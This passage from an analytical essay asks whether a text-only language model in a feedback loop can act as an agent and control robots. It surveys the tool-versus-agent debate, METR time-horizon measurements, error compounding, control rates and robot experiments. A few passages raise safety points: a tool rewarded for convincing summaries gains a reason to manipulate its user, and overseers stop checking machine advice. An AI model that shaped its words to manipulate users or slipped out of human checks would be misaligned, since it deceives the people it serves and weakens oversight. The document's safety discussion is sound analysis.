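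Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while the agent executes the action. He expected the calculation to remain a separate step in almost any software, so programmers could always choose the summary, which he thought would be far safer. One objection was that a tool might have to act to gather data. Karnofsky answered that it could treat its data as fixed and report that more data would help.

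In a discussion the year before, Karnofsky had written the tool as a few lines of code. The code loops through every possible action, predicting each outcome and keeping the best action so far, then ends with `report($leading_action)`. Changing "report" to "execute" turns the tool into an agent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's co-founder, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the tool was less simple and less safe than it sounded. He pointed out that nobody can check all possible actions. Even Google Maps needs shortcuts to search a road network, and mathematicians and programmers took decades to prove that 20 moves are enough to solve any Rubik's Cube. A tool that planned better than people would therefore need a powerful planner, much like an agent's.

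Yudkowsky also thought that the `report` step was harder than it looked. A chess computer's reason for a move may be a tree of billions of positions, and a person cannot tell by looking at a DNA sequence that it will produce a protein that cures cancer. If programmers make the tool prefer plans that its user will find convincing, they give it a reason to choose its words for their effect on the user.

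Nor did he accept that most software only makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without asking anyone.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about safety, but both their arguments support claim B because they imply that a good enough tool is close to being an agent. Karnofsky's proposal depends on the execution step being separate and easy to leave out, which also makes it easy to put back in. Yudkowsky replied that most of the machinery is in the planning, which a tool already does.

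Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy argued in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey from the mid-2010s, that the owners of an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, would be tempted to turn it into an agent because an agent would get more done. Stock trading had already gone this way, since trading programs act within fractions of a second and would be useless if a person had to approve each trade.

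The essayist Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* develops the argument from Amdahl's law, a rule about computer performance. Under this rule, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a decision, better software can at most double the overall speed. Suppose that in the brew.py job the model takes 10 seconds a round and a person takes 50 seconds to read and approve each command. The seven rounds then take 7 minutes. A model ten times faster would cut this to just under 6 minutes, while removing the person and keeping the slow model would cut it to 70 seconds.

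People may also stop being useful for checking a system's work. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, including mouse slips.

Gwern also argues that an agent can always behave like a tool by choosing only to answer. The best agent should therefore do at least as well as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. Acting often helps even when the only aim is a good answer, because an agent can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and when to stop.

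The argument assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when doing nothing is best. It also compares only how well the agent and the tool perform, so it doesn't address Karnofsky's reason for wanting a tool, which was that an agent's mistakes take effect before anyone has seen them.

### When people use only some of the answers

A system is more of an agent the more of its outputs take effect unchecked and the longer it goes on acting on the results. Gwern's comparison leaves this out. Someone might ask a model for ten ways to reorganise a warehouse, throw away nine, change half of the tenth and carry it out in March. The model affected the warehouse, but the person set the goal, chose the plan and decided when to act. In the loop that fixed brew.py, by contrast, every command took effect within seconds and its result shaped the next one.

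Some researchers want to keep AI at the low end of this scale. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that general intelligence could take the form of a large collection of services, each with a bounded job, without anyone building a single agent with its own goals. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions about it without acting. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), the proposal emphasises models of the world with explicit uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues want to use such a system for science and as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent's command runs, the Scientist AI would estimate how likely it is to cause harm, and other software would block the command if the risk was too high.

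As a guardrail, though, the Scientist AI would itself sit inside a wrapper. It would have no goals and would only answer questions, but its answer to "is this harmful?" would stop or permit an action with nobody in between, just as the steering angles took effect directly in the driving example.

Leaving the decision to a person is also less of a barrier than it looks. *The Cartesian Cut* warns that a system without actuators can still influence what people do by shaping their beliefs and the options they consider, and that people assigned to check a machine's advice often stop checking. Gwern observes that drivers who follow Google Maps down a side street have become its actuators, and enough of them can cause a traffic jam.

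None of this counts against claim B, because how selectively people use a system's answers describes those people, not the system. A system that answers well but whose owner ignores most of its answers will act as soon as the owner, or someone else with access to it, writes the loop that carries them out.

### The line between the model and the wrapper

*The Cartesian Cut* is mostly about the line between the model and its wrapper, which the paper calls the runtime. The title refers to Descartes's division between mind and body. The paper argues that brains have no such line. Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep the body upright and breathing, later-evolved circuits adjust them, and predictions exist because they improve control. A language-model agent is built in the opposite order. Training first produces a predictor of text, and engineers then attach the means to act. The model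 can learn about its situation from moment to moment only through text or another set format that the runtime can produce.

The limit of 50 rounds is a small example. The wrapper enforces it, but unless the instructions mention it, the model has no information about it and may start rewriting all of brew.py in round 49. A designer who thought of this would prevent it by adding one sentence to the history. But for a task like keeping a robot steady, nobody fully understands which facts the model would need.

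A language model that acts by issuing text commands starts out with know-how that would be very hard to gain by acting, because text written by people already contains the results of their trial and error. Its commands are also readable, so engineers can log them, restrict them or run them on an isolated computer where they can do no damage.

The paper also describes several drawbacks. Small changes to the wrapper, such as a different command format, can change how well the model does the same task. A poor wrapper can also make a model look weak until a minor repair reveals abilities that nobody had tested for. This complicates claim C, since a failure may come from the wrapper even when the model and its inputs are adequate. A model that has only read about actions may also describe them fluently but misjudge whether a particular gripper can open a particular jar.

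METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into the first of these problems when it moved its tests to new software in January. It left out several older models, partly because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the software that handles their commands (METR, 2026).

The line between model and wrapper can also shift. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding them for succeeding with tools, and a model that has practised on thousands of repairs learns when to look something up, try again or stop. *The Cartesian Cut* predicts that this training will move more control into models, which should make agents more capable and harder to oversee from outside. It also says its concerns would be weaker if current agents stayed reliable over long jobs regardless of how their wrappers were built, because there would then be less reason to build control into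 the model. The paper reports no experiments, so the evidence has to come from testing agents on long jobs.

### What the loop has achieved in software

Software is the easiest place to run such tests, because files, commands and error messages are already text. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. People first attempt each task, and METR records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks inside a wrapper. For each model METR fits a curve

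ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

where p is the chance that the model succeeds and t is the time the task takes a person. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. A model with a horizon of 16 hours and b = 0.7 would complete half of all 16-hour tasks and about 80% of four-hour tasks. The hours describe how difficult the task is for people, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

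*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a time horizon of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, an early text-only model, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though with wide error bars. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

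To check how far these numbers can be trusted, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for the models. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

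In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, a 12-hour horizon could really be 5 or 28 hours.

Gary Marcus, whose definition of AGI included Wozniak's kitchen test, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) that success half the time is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. He also suspects that much of the recent progress came from code interpreters, automatic checks and better wrappers, more than from larger models. If he is right, that would support the thesis, which is about a model with a wrapper.

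The leading models in these tests are multimodal. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, accepts text and images and produces only text, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). But the tasks are mostly coding work, and image input made almost no difference when DeepSeek added it to a model that types commands. A text-only model of the same quality would probably score nearly as well.

The loop works less well when no test can show whether the job is done. METR's November update also included open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The brew.py job went well partly because round 4 produced a clear failure, whereas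 a bad research idea doesn't produce an error message.

Results from ordinary work support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These rates are far below what a 27-hour horizon would suggest, though the models and tasks differ. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

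The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, goes beyond code. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, including design and animation work, that clients had already paid professionals to do. Evaluators judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. At first the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

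Fable 5.2 can only write text, so every drawing or animation it delivers has to come from software that its text controls. Text output is therefore enough for much visual work. But Fable 5.2 also accepts images as input, and a text-only model would probably do much worse on projects of this kind, because it would have to judge its drawing from the code that produced it.

### Laboratory equipment

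A language model's commands can also control machines that handle physical material. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system in which GPT-4, receiving only text, worked in a loop where it could search the web, run Python code, look things up in the equipment's documentation and run experiments. Asked to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms, it found suitable conditions online and wrote a program for a robot that moves measured amounts of liquid. The first version used the wrong command for the heater, but the model looked up the right one and corrected the program. Chemical analysis confirmed that both reactions had produced the intended compounds. People carried the sample plates between instruments.

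In another test, the model had to identify the coloured liquids in a plate it could not see. It requested a measurement of how much light each sample absorbed at each wavelength, then wrote code to find the peaks. It got the colours right after the researchers gave it a hint about how coloured liquids absorb light. An instrument can replace sight in this way when someone has already worked out what to measure.

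In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger version of the loop. GPT-5, a multimodal model, designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory prepared them and measured the yield. The model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the protein cost 40% less to make than with the best earlier recipe. Robots did most of the handling, while people prepared the supplies and supervised. The reactions take hours, so the model's speed in designing the next batch hardly mattered.

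## What does feedback add, and how fast must the loop run?

Feedback supplies facts about a particular situation, such as the yield of a new mixture or which of two unlabelled jars holds the sugar. GPT-5 could not have written Ginkgo's cheapest recipe in the first round, however much biochemistry it knew, because nobody had yet measured how those mixtures behaved. Feedback also gives the model a chance to correct errors, including errors in movement. A gripper that closes a centimetre short will miss the mug even if the instruction was correct.

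In one test from Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), multimodal models were given a map of a hallway and control of a simulated four-legged robot with no camera. They had to write every walking command before the robot set off. On a short L-shaped hallway, models improved after a few practice runs. On a longer course, two of the strongest, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, never finished, even after twenty practice runs. A robot that turns 2 degrees too far will be 35 centimetres off its line after 10 metres, and a fixed plan provides no way to detect the error.

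### How errors add up

If each step of a job has an independent 2% chance of going wrong, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the job, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. If the agent checks the result of each step and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 82%.

| Errors repaired | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
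| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82% | 13% | about 2 in a billion |
| 9 in 10 | 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 99 in 100 | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |

A model that repairs nine out of ten of its errors can do a job ten times as long with the same chance of success, just as it could if it made a tenth as many errors.

The table assumes that repairs are free and immediate. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use a slightly more realistic model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error. A contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good, for example by sending a payment twice, and some chance of repairing the error. If it never repairs anything, about one run in ten has still not failed after 100 steps. With a 25% chance of repair at each step, about six in ten have not. An error is then five times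 as likely to disappear as to become permanent. (Wang and colleagues chose these numbers as an illustration and did not measure them.)

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the first row of the table to text itself. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reproduces the formula from his slides:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Here e is the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and n is the number of tokens. If e is 1%, half of all answers would be wrong after about 70 tokens, and if e is 0.1%, after about 700. This would defeat the thesis, because all of a text-only model's output, including the commands it sends to an actuator, consists of tokens.

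The algebra is right, so the dispute is about the assumptions. LeCun himself called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Fridman asked whether an answer that had started to go wrong might return to the truth, since the truth is common in the training data. LeCun replied that there are far too many possible prompts for training to cover more than a tiny share of them.

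Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists two further assumptions, that the chance of error is the same at every token and that no error can be repaired. The second matters more, because the exponential decline comes from errors that are never repaired. If every error in the model with clean and contaminated runs can be repaired, the share of clean runs settles at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.03), or 89%, and stays there however long the job is.

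*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a recent formal version of the argument, makes explicit the assumption that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This is reasonable when comparing an answer word by word with a reference text, but wrong when an answer reaches a false intermediate result, then goes back and fixes it. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted errors in models' reasoning on maths problems and let the models continue. Every model showed some ability to correct the errors, including text-only models such as Llama 3.3 70B, which its developer had not advertised as trained to do so.

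Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the assumption that every token matters equally. They cite measurements suggesting that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and argue that the rest are nearly always correct. For a 1,000-token answer with a 1% error rate per token, LeCun's formula gives a 0.004% chance of being right, but if only 90 of the tokens matter, the chance is 40%. The chance still falls exponentially with length, though more slowly, unless the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues only hypothesise. That may well hold for an essay with one thesis, but it seems less likely for a cleaning robot, which has new decisions to make in every room.

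Voting among several replies can also correct a model's errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), language models solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system collected at least three replies and used the one that won the vote. If a single reply were wrong one time in a thousand, and the errors were unrelated, a wrong move would be first to three votes about once in 100 million moves. Without voting, a run of a million moves at that error rate would practically never succeed.

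Voting on the puzzle needs no feedback from the world because the rules determine every right move. Voting doesn't help with the unlabelled jars, where every vote is the same guess. More thinking can correct mistakes in reasoning, but the model has to get a missing fact from outside.

So LeCun's formula poorly describes a system that checks its work, though it still applies to any errors the system fails to notice. How many errors go unnoticed has to be measured.

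### Noticing the mistake

Agents often fail to act on evidence of an error. Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were answering research questions. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample excludes successful runs, where agents may have used such evidence, so it cannot show how often feedback works.

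In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the next 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, and it used nothing from the feedback loop that was running the whole time.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found that in software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Of the runs that contained a mistake, 69.5% did not solve the task. LeCun's assumption that errors are independent is therefore false, but this partly supports his pessimism, because one error makes the next more likely. Some of the clustering must also come from difficult tasks, which produce many errors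 without one causing another.

The ability to recover from mistakes seems to improve with better models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that a newer model adapted to its mistakes much more than GPT-4, which tended to repeat the failed action. Both models still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback.

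Whether errors compound over a whole job is less clear. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a person would need to do the task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In 2026 Ord withdrew the suggestion, concluding that the failure rate declines as a task goes on.

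*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curves behind this conclusion cannot support it. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and agents get through each hour of an easy task 90% of the time and each hour of a hard task 50% of the time. Average success is 70% at one hour. A constant failure rate would predict 49% at two hours and 24% at four, but the averages are 53% and 36%. The agents seem to become more reliable as they go, although no task's failure rate has changed, because nearly all the successes at longer lengths come from the easy tasks.

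Zhao addresses this by running each task twice. If the failure rate within each task is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, which is 53% of the time in the example. For five frontier models in the first version of METR's data, both runs succeeded more often than this rule predicts. Either the models' failure rate rises during a task, or human time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for a model. Results from the newer version of the data differ depending on how METR obtained the human times.

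### Feedback in words

A text-only model can use feedback from a robot if other software puts it into words. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) tried this at Google in *Inner Monologue*, with InstructGPT, a text-only OpenAI model, and a real robot arm. InstructGPT chose which object to move next and where to put it. Image-recognition software detected which objects were visible and whether the last move had worked, and both results went into the model's input as text. The researchers added random errors of a few millimetres to the arm's movements, so it often missed.

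The arm had to finish a stack of blocks and to sort food from condiments, with ten attempts at each. When InstructGPT received a list of objects only once, at the start, it succeeded 20% of the time. Updating the list after every move raised this to 45%, while reporting only success or failure raised it to 40%. With both kinds of feedback, it succeeded 90% of the time. The model used the success reports to decide when to try again, and the new lists included objects that had been hidden behind others.

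In an office kitchen, PaLM, a text-only Google model, directed a mobile robot through 120 trials. When the model received feedback on how the robot's actions turned out, the system completed 60% of the tasks. SayCan, an earlier Google system that picks from the same trained skills but gives the model no such feedback, completed 31%. In some trials, people deliberately made the robot's actions fail. SayCan then completed almost none of the tasks, because its model was not told that an action had failed and so did not retry it.

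This is direct evidence from real robots for claim B with text-only models. But trained skills controlled all the movement, and in the kitchen a person described the objects to the model. The models also sometimes ignored the feedback and chose objects that weren't there.

### The same model with and without replanning

In Inner Monologue, feedback affected only the choice of the next skill. *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) let the model change the control program itself. GPT-5.5, a multimodal model, wrote a short Python function that moved a simulated arm, then rewrote it every 50 steps of a 500-step episode using new pictures and measurements. With the same model, tasks and number of steps, *VLCP* also tested a version in which GPT-5.5 wrote the function once, at the start, and never saw the scene again.

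| Tasks (one episode each) | With replanning | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking up objects (10) | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Kitchen scenes (30) | 33.3% | 3.3% |
| Living-room scenes (17) | 23.5% | 0% |
| All (57) | 35.1% | 3.5% |

That is 20 successes against 2, far too large a difference to be due to chance. Naouali and colleagues also write that the confidence intervals do not overlap in any of the three groups, which can't be right. By their formula, 6 successes in 10 gives an interval of 31% to 83%, which overlaps the interval of 2% to 40% for 1 in 10.

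Even without replanning, the function received the positions of the hand and the objects at every step and could react to them, but it could not change its own logic. If it closed the gripper too high, it would keep doing so. With replanning, 55 of 75 logged pick-and-place episodes contained a failed grasp, and in 15 of those 55 (27%) a later version of the function lifted the object, typically three rewrites after the miss.

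Some of the gain may not come from feedback. Replanning gave GPT-5.5 about ten calls instead of one, and each call had to cover only the next part of the job, which is easier than writing the whole program. A third version, with ten calls but no new observations, would separate the two effects. Still, the recoveries after failed grasps are hard to explain without feedback.

We don't know whether a text-only model would have done as well, because GPT-5.5 also had pictures and nobody has run the experiment without them. The simulator supplied exact object positions as numbers, and the researchers identified failed grasps from numbers alone, by checking that the hand was near the object, the gripper was closed and the object had not risen. A text-only model could read those numbers too.

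### How fast the loop must run

GPT-5.5 took a median of 18.8 seconds for each rewrite. Whether a delay like that matters depends on how quickly things go wrong in the meantime. A pole balanced on its end is the standard example. When it leans by a small angle θ, gravity makes it lean further, in proportion to the lean:

θ″ = (g/L) θ

where θ″ is the acceleration of the angle, g is 9.81 m/s² and L is the height of the weight above the pivot. The growing solution is

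θ(t) = θ₀ e^(t/τ), with τ = √(L/g)

For L = 1 metre, τ is 0.32 seconds. A small error therefore grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 0.32 seconds until something corrects it. The growth between one decision and the next depends on the control rate:

| Decisions per second | Time between decisions | Growth of a small error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 83 | 0.012 s | 4% |
| 5 | 0.2 s | 1.9 times |
| 0.4 | 2.5 s | about 2,500 times |
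| 0.2 | 5 s | about 6 million times |

People react in roughly 0.2 seconds, which is fast enough to balance a broom. A pencil's weight is spread evenly along its length, which changes the formula to τ = √(2ℓ/3g), where ℓ is the length. For a 15-centimetre pencil, τ is only 0.10 seconds and errors grow about sevenfold in 0.2 seconds, so hardly anyone can balance one. The numbers in the last two rows are meaningless because the equation holds only for small angles. A pole that starts a tenth of a degree from vertical will be falling to the floor within about two seconds.

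The top and bottom rows show the rates that Berman and colleagues reported in July 2026 for a legged robot whose motors the model drives directly. A legged robot is harder to control than a pole because many joints have to respond together each time a foot touches the ground. They estimate that real-time control needs about 83 decisions a second, which is 200 to 400 times the 0.2 to 0.4 that models managed without extended reasoning. Reasoning widens the gap. Text-only requests took 2 to 8 seconds, requests with images usually 5 to 15, and requests with a lot of reasoning 15 to 60.

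Faster computers will narrow the gap. If each joint command takes three tokens, updating the robot's 12 joints 83 times a second requires about 3,000 tokens a second, and each reply has to arrive within 12 milliseconds.

Berman and colleagues dealt with the delay by pausing the simulator while the model worked out its answer. Two seconds of balancing at 83 decisions a second requires 166 decisions, which take between 5 and 22 minutes at 2 to 8 seconds each. Pausing is a fair way to test whether a model can choose the right direction to push, and the researchers present it as an upper bound. But success in the paused simulator does not mean that the same model could keep a real robot on its feet, because a real robot would keep falling while the model computed its answer.

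### Tasks that can wait

A robot arm fixed to a bench can hold its position while it waits for a command, and a plate on the counter will still be there a minute later. Berman and colleagues therefore left the simulator running during their arm tests. Slow answers delay such an arm's work but don't necessarily make it worse. The same is true of most laboratory work and of typing commands into a computer.

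Even a robot fixed to a bench can need fast feedback if something else is moving. Water pouring at 50 millilitres a second fills a 250-millilitre mug in five seconds. A model that answers every five seconds can start the pour, but its next reply may come too late to prevent a spill.

The usual solution is for the model to write a fast controller instead of making each decision itself. For the pole, the whole program can be:

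```
def control(lean, speed):
    return -(40 * lean + 10 * speed)
```

The result is the angular acceleration that the motor should give the pole. Gravity contributes 9.81 times the lean, so the motor always overcomes it, and with these numbers an error shrinks by a factor of e every 0.2 seconds. A cheap processor can run this thousands of times a second. The model needs to be called only once, to write the program, and can take an hour to do it. In tests by Berman and colleagues, several models that were poor at driving a four-legged robot's motors directly could write a program that kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, about the length of the trials.

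The Python functions in VLCP were also fast controllers, but without replanning they succeeded in 2 of 57 episodes. A fast controller corrects only the kinds of error its author foresaw. The formula covers the few ways the pole can fall, but a grasp can fail because the gripper is too high, the object has slipped or something is in the way. The model has to look again when something unforeseen happens, which may be every few seconds or every few minutes. Naouali and colleagues tested only an interval of 50 steps.

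Both loops are useful for pouring. The model can write "stop when the scale has gained 250 grams", and a simple program will stop the water in time. But if someone has swapped the mug for an espresso cup, the same program will overfill it unless the model checks the cup before the pour begins.

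## What kinds of written commands can move a robot?

A program that stops the water at 250 grams is one of several kinds of text that can move a machine. A model can write anything from the name of a movement the robot can already perform to the force each motor should apply. The table shows six output channels for moving a mug onto a tray, starting with the one that leaves the least work to the model.

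| What the model writes | Example | What turns it into motion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The name of a trained skill | "pick up the mug" | A network trained on a fixed list of skills |
| An instruction in ordinary language | "pick up the mug by its handle" | A network trained to follow instructions |
| A control program | `put_first_on_second("mug", "tray")` | Ready-made software for seeing, grasping and placing |
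| The whole path of the gripper | 60 positions, from above the mug to the tray | Geometry and motor controllers |
| The next position of the gripper | "4 cm lower, gripper open" | Geometry and motor controllers, then a new observation |
| A command for each joint | "elbow: 2.1 newton-metres" | The motors, with little or nothing in between |

If a trained network carries out the language model's commands, a success shows that the model specified the right movement, but not whether it could have produced the movement itself.

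### Choosing from a list of trained skills

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, connected PaLM, Google's text-only language model, to a one-armed wheeled robot and called the system SayCan. They first trained networks to perform short skills, such as "pick up the sponge", using human demonstrations and reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards for success.

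Asked to help with a spilled drink, a language model that writes freely might offer to call a cleaner. SayCan avoids this by making PaLM score a fixed list. The wrapper calculates how probable PaLM makes each skill's name as the next step of a reply. A separate network, which receives the camera image, estimates how likely each skill is to succeed from the robot's present situation. The robot performs the skill with the highest product:

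score = p(skill's name | instruction, steps so far) × p(success | what the camera shows)

With invented numbers, the first step after a spill might look like this:

| Skill | Useful, according to PaLM | Likely to succeed here | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pick up the sponge | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

PaLM alone would make the robot reach for a sponge that is not in view. Once the robot has found a sponge, the wrapper adds "find a sponge" to the text, the chance of picking it up rises to perhaps 0.85, and the pick-up skill scores highest in the next round. The cycle ends when "done" gets the highest score.

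In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose the right steps for 84% of 101 instructions and completed 74%. Without the success estimates, it chose the right steps for only 67%. Without PaLM, the trained networks completed none of the instructions as written, because they had learned only short commands. When software first matched each instruction to the closest commands they had learned, they completed 9%, all of them requests for a single skill. The robot's performance also depended on which language model it used. When Ahn and colleagues replaced PaLM with FLAN, a smaller text-only model, and kept the same skills, the share of completed instructions fell to 61%.

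The skills limited the system too. In a real office kitchen, SayCan still chose the right steps 81% of the time but completed only 60% of the instructions. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers, PaLM planned all 21 requests correctly and the robot completed a third of them. A better language model would not have helped with those failures. (The 31% that SayCan scored against Inner Monologue came from a different set of trials.)

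### Instructing a trained robot model

A vision-language-action model is a network trained on robot data to turn camera images and an instruction into robot motions. Unlike SayCan's skills, it accepts instructions in ordinary sentences, including some that nobody wrote in advance, so another model can direct it by writing a series of short instructions.

In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) built such a pair at the company Physical Intelligence. A multimodal model received camera images and a request, such as one for a vegetarian sandwich. It wrote a command such as "pick up one slice of bread", and reconsidered the command every second or whenever the user interrupted. To train the model, Shi and colleagues cut recordings of human-operated robots into skills of one to three seconds, and used another model to invent a request that could have led to each skill.

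Hi Robot was tested on clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, with 20 trials of each. When a human expert gave the commands, the vision-language-action model carried them out almost flawlessly. GPT-4o, a much larger multimodal model with no training on the robot's data, did far worse in the expert's place. It issued commands to pick up new objects while the gripper was still full, and once produced the command "pick up bermuda triangle". Hi Robot's accuracy in choosing commands averaged more than 40% higher than GPT-4o's.

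Here the movements were good and the problem was GPT-4o's commands, whereas in SayCan's drawer test the plans were right but the movements failed. GPT-4o's failures look more like a capability limit, since it dates from 2024 and Berman and colleagues found that newer general models are much better at supervising a vision-language-action model.

Some systems replace the written command with a vector, or list of numbers. In Figure's *Helix*, a control system for humanoid robots introduced in 2025, a multimodal model updates the vector seven to nine times a second. A much smaller network uses the latest vector and its own camera images to set the positions of the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. Figure trained both networks together on about 500 hours of behaviour by human-operated robots. The vector got its meaning from that training, so a model that wasn't part of it could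 not write a useful one.

A text-only model could still write the one-sentence instruction that a user would otherwise speak to Helix. When told to "pick up the desert item", the robot picked up a toy cactus. The networks trained on robot data supply what such a sentence leaves out, including where to hold the cactus and how hard to squeeze.

### Writing the control program

A program can specify more than a sentence can. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, used Codex, a text-only OpenAI model trained on code, to write Python programs for robots. The prompt listed functions that Codex could call and gave examples of instructions with matching code. Asked to move a mug slightly to the right, a model in this set-up could write:

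```
x, y = get_pos("mug")
put_first_on_second("mug", [x + 0.05, y])
```

The first line calls an object detector to find the mug, and the second calls a ready-made movement that picks something up and puts it down. The language model supplies the distance, 5 centimetres, and the direction.

Code also allows arithmetic, conditions and loops. Codex wrote a loop that moved a block right in 5-centimetre steps until it was no longer left of a bowl, although the prompt contained no example of such a loop. Another program moved the robot sideways until it saw an apple. When someone then asked for the same thing but faster, to the left and with a banana, Codex changed the fruit, reversed the sign of the speed and doubled it, although the request didn't say how much faster to go.

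Liang and colleagues compared the method in simulation with CLIPort, a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations, running 50 trials of each task:

| Tasks | CLIPort | Code as Policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar, with several steps | 78.8% | 97.2% |
| Familiar, with precise positions | 97.3% | 89.3% |
| New instructions and objects, several steps | 0% | 80.0% |
| New instructions and objects, precise positions | about 0% | 62.0% |

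CLIPort did better only on familiar tasks with precise positions, and it almost never succeeded with new instructions. The comparison somewhat favors Codex, because the same ready-made movement did all the grasping. Liang and colleagues also ran the method on real robots, which drew shapes and handled objects in a kitchen, but they did not measure success rates in those tests.

How much physical skill the model supplies therefore depends on the functions it can call. When it calls `put_first_on_second`, it supplies almost none. In another test, Codex wrote a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, so the skill came from the formula it wrote. Liang and colleagues thought the system would fail at requests such as building a house from blocks, because the prompt had no examples of complex structures. They also noted that their object detectors could not detect whether a path was "bumpy".

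According to the survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a more basic difficulty is that programs consist of discrete symbols, while real movement is continuous, partly random and dependent on the robot's shape, calibration and contact with objects. Another survey, *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), lists several systems that respond by monitoring programs as they run and revising them. VLCP, in which GPT-5.5 rewrote its program every 50 steps, does the same. At least for handling objects, writing a program once and running it without revision is now mostly of historical interest.

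### Writing the gripper's path

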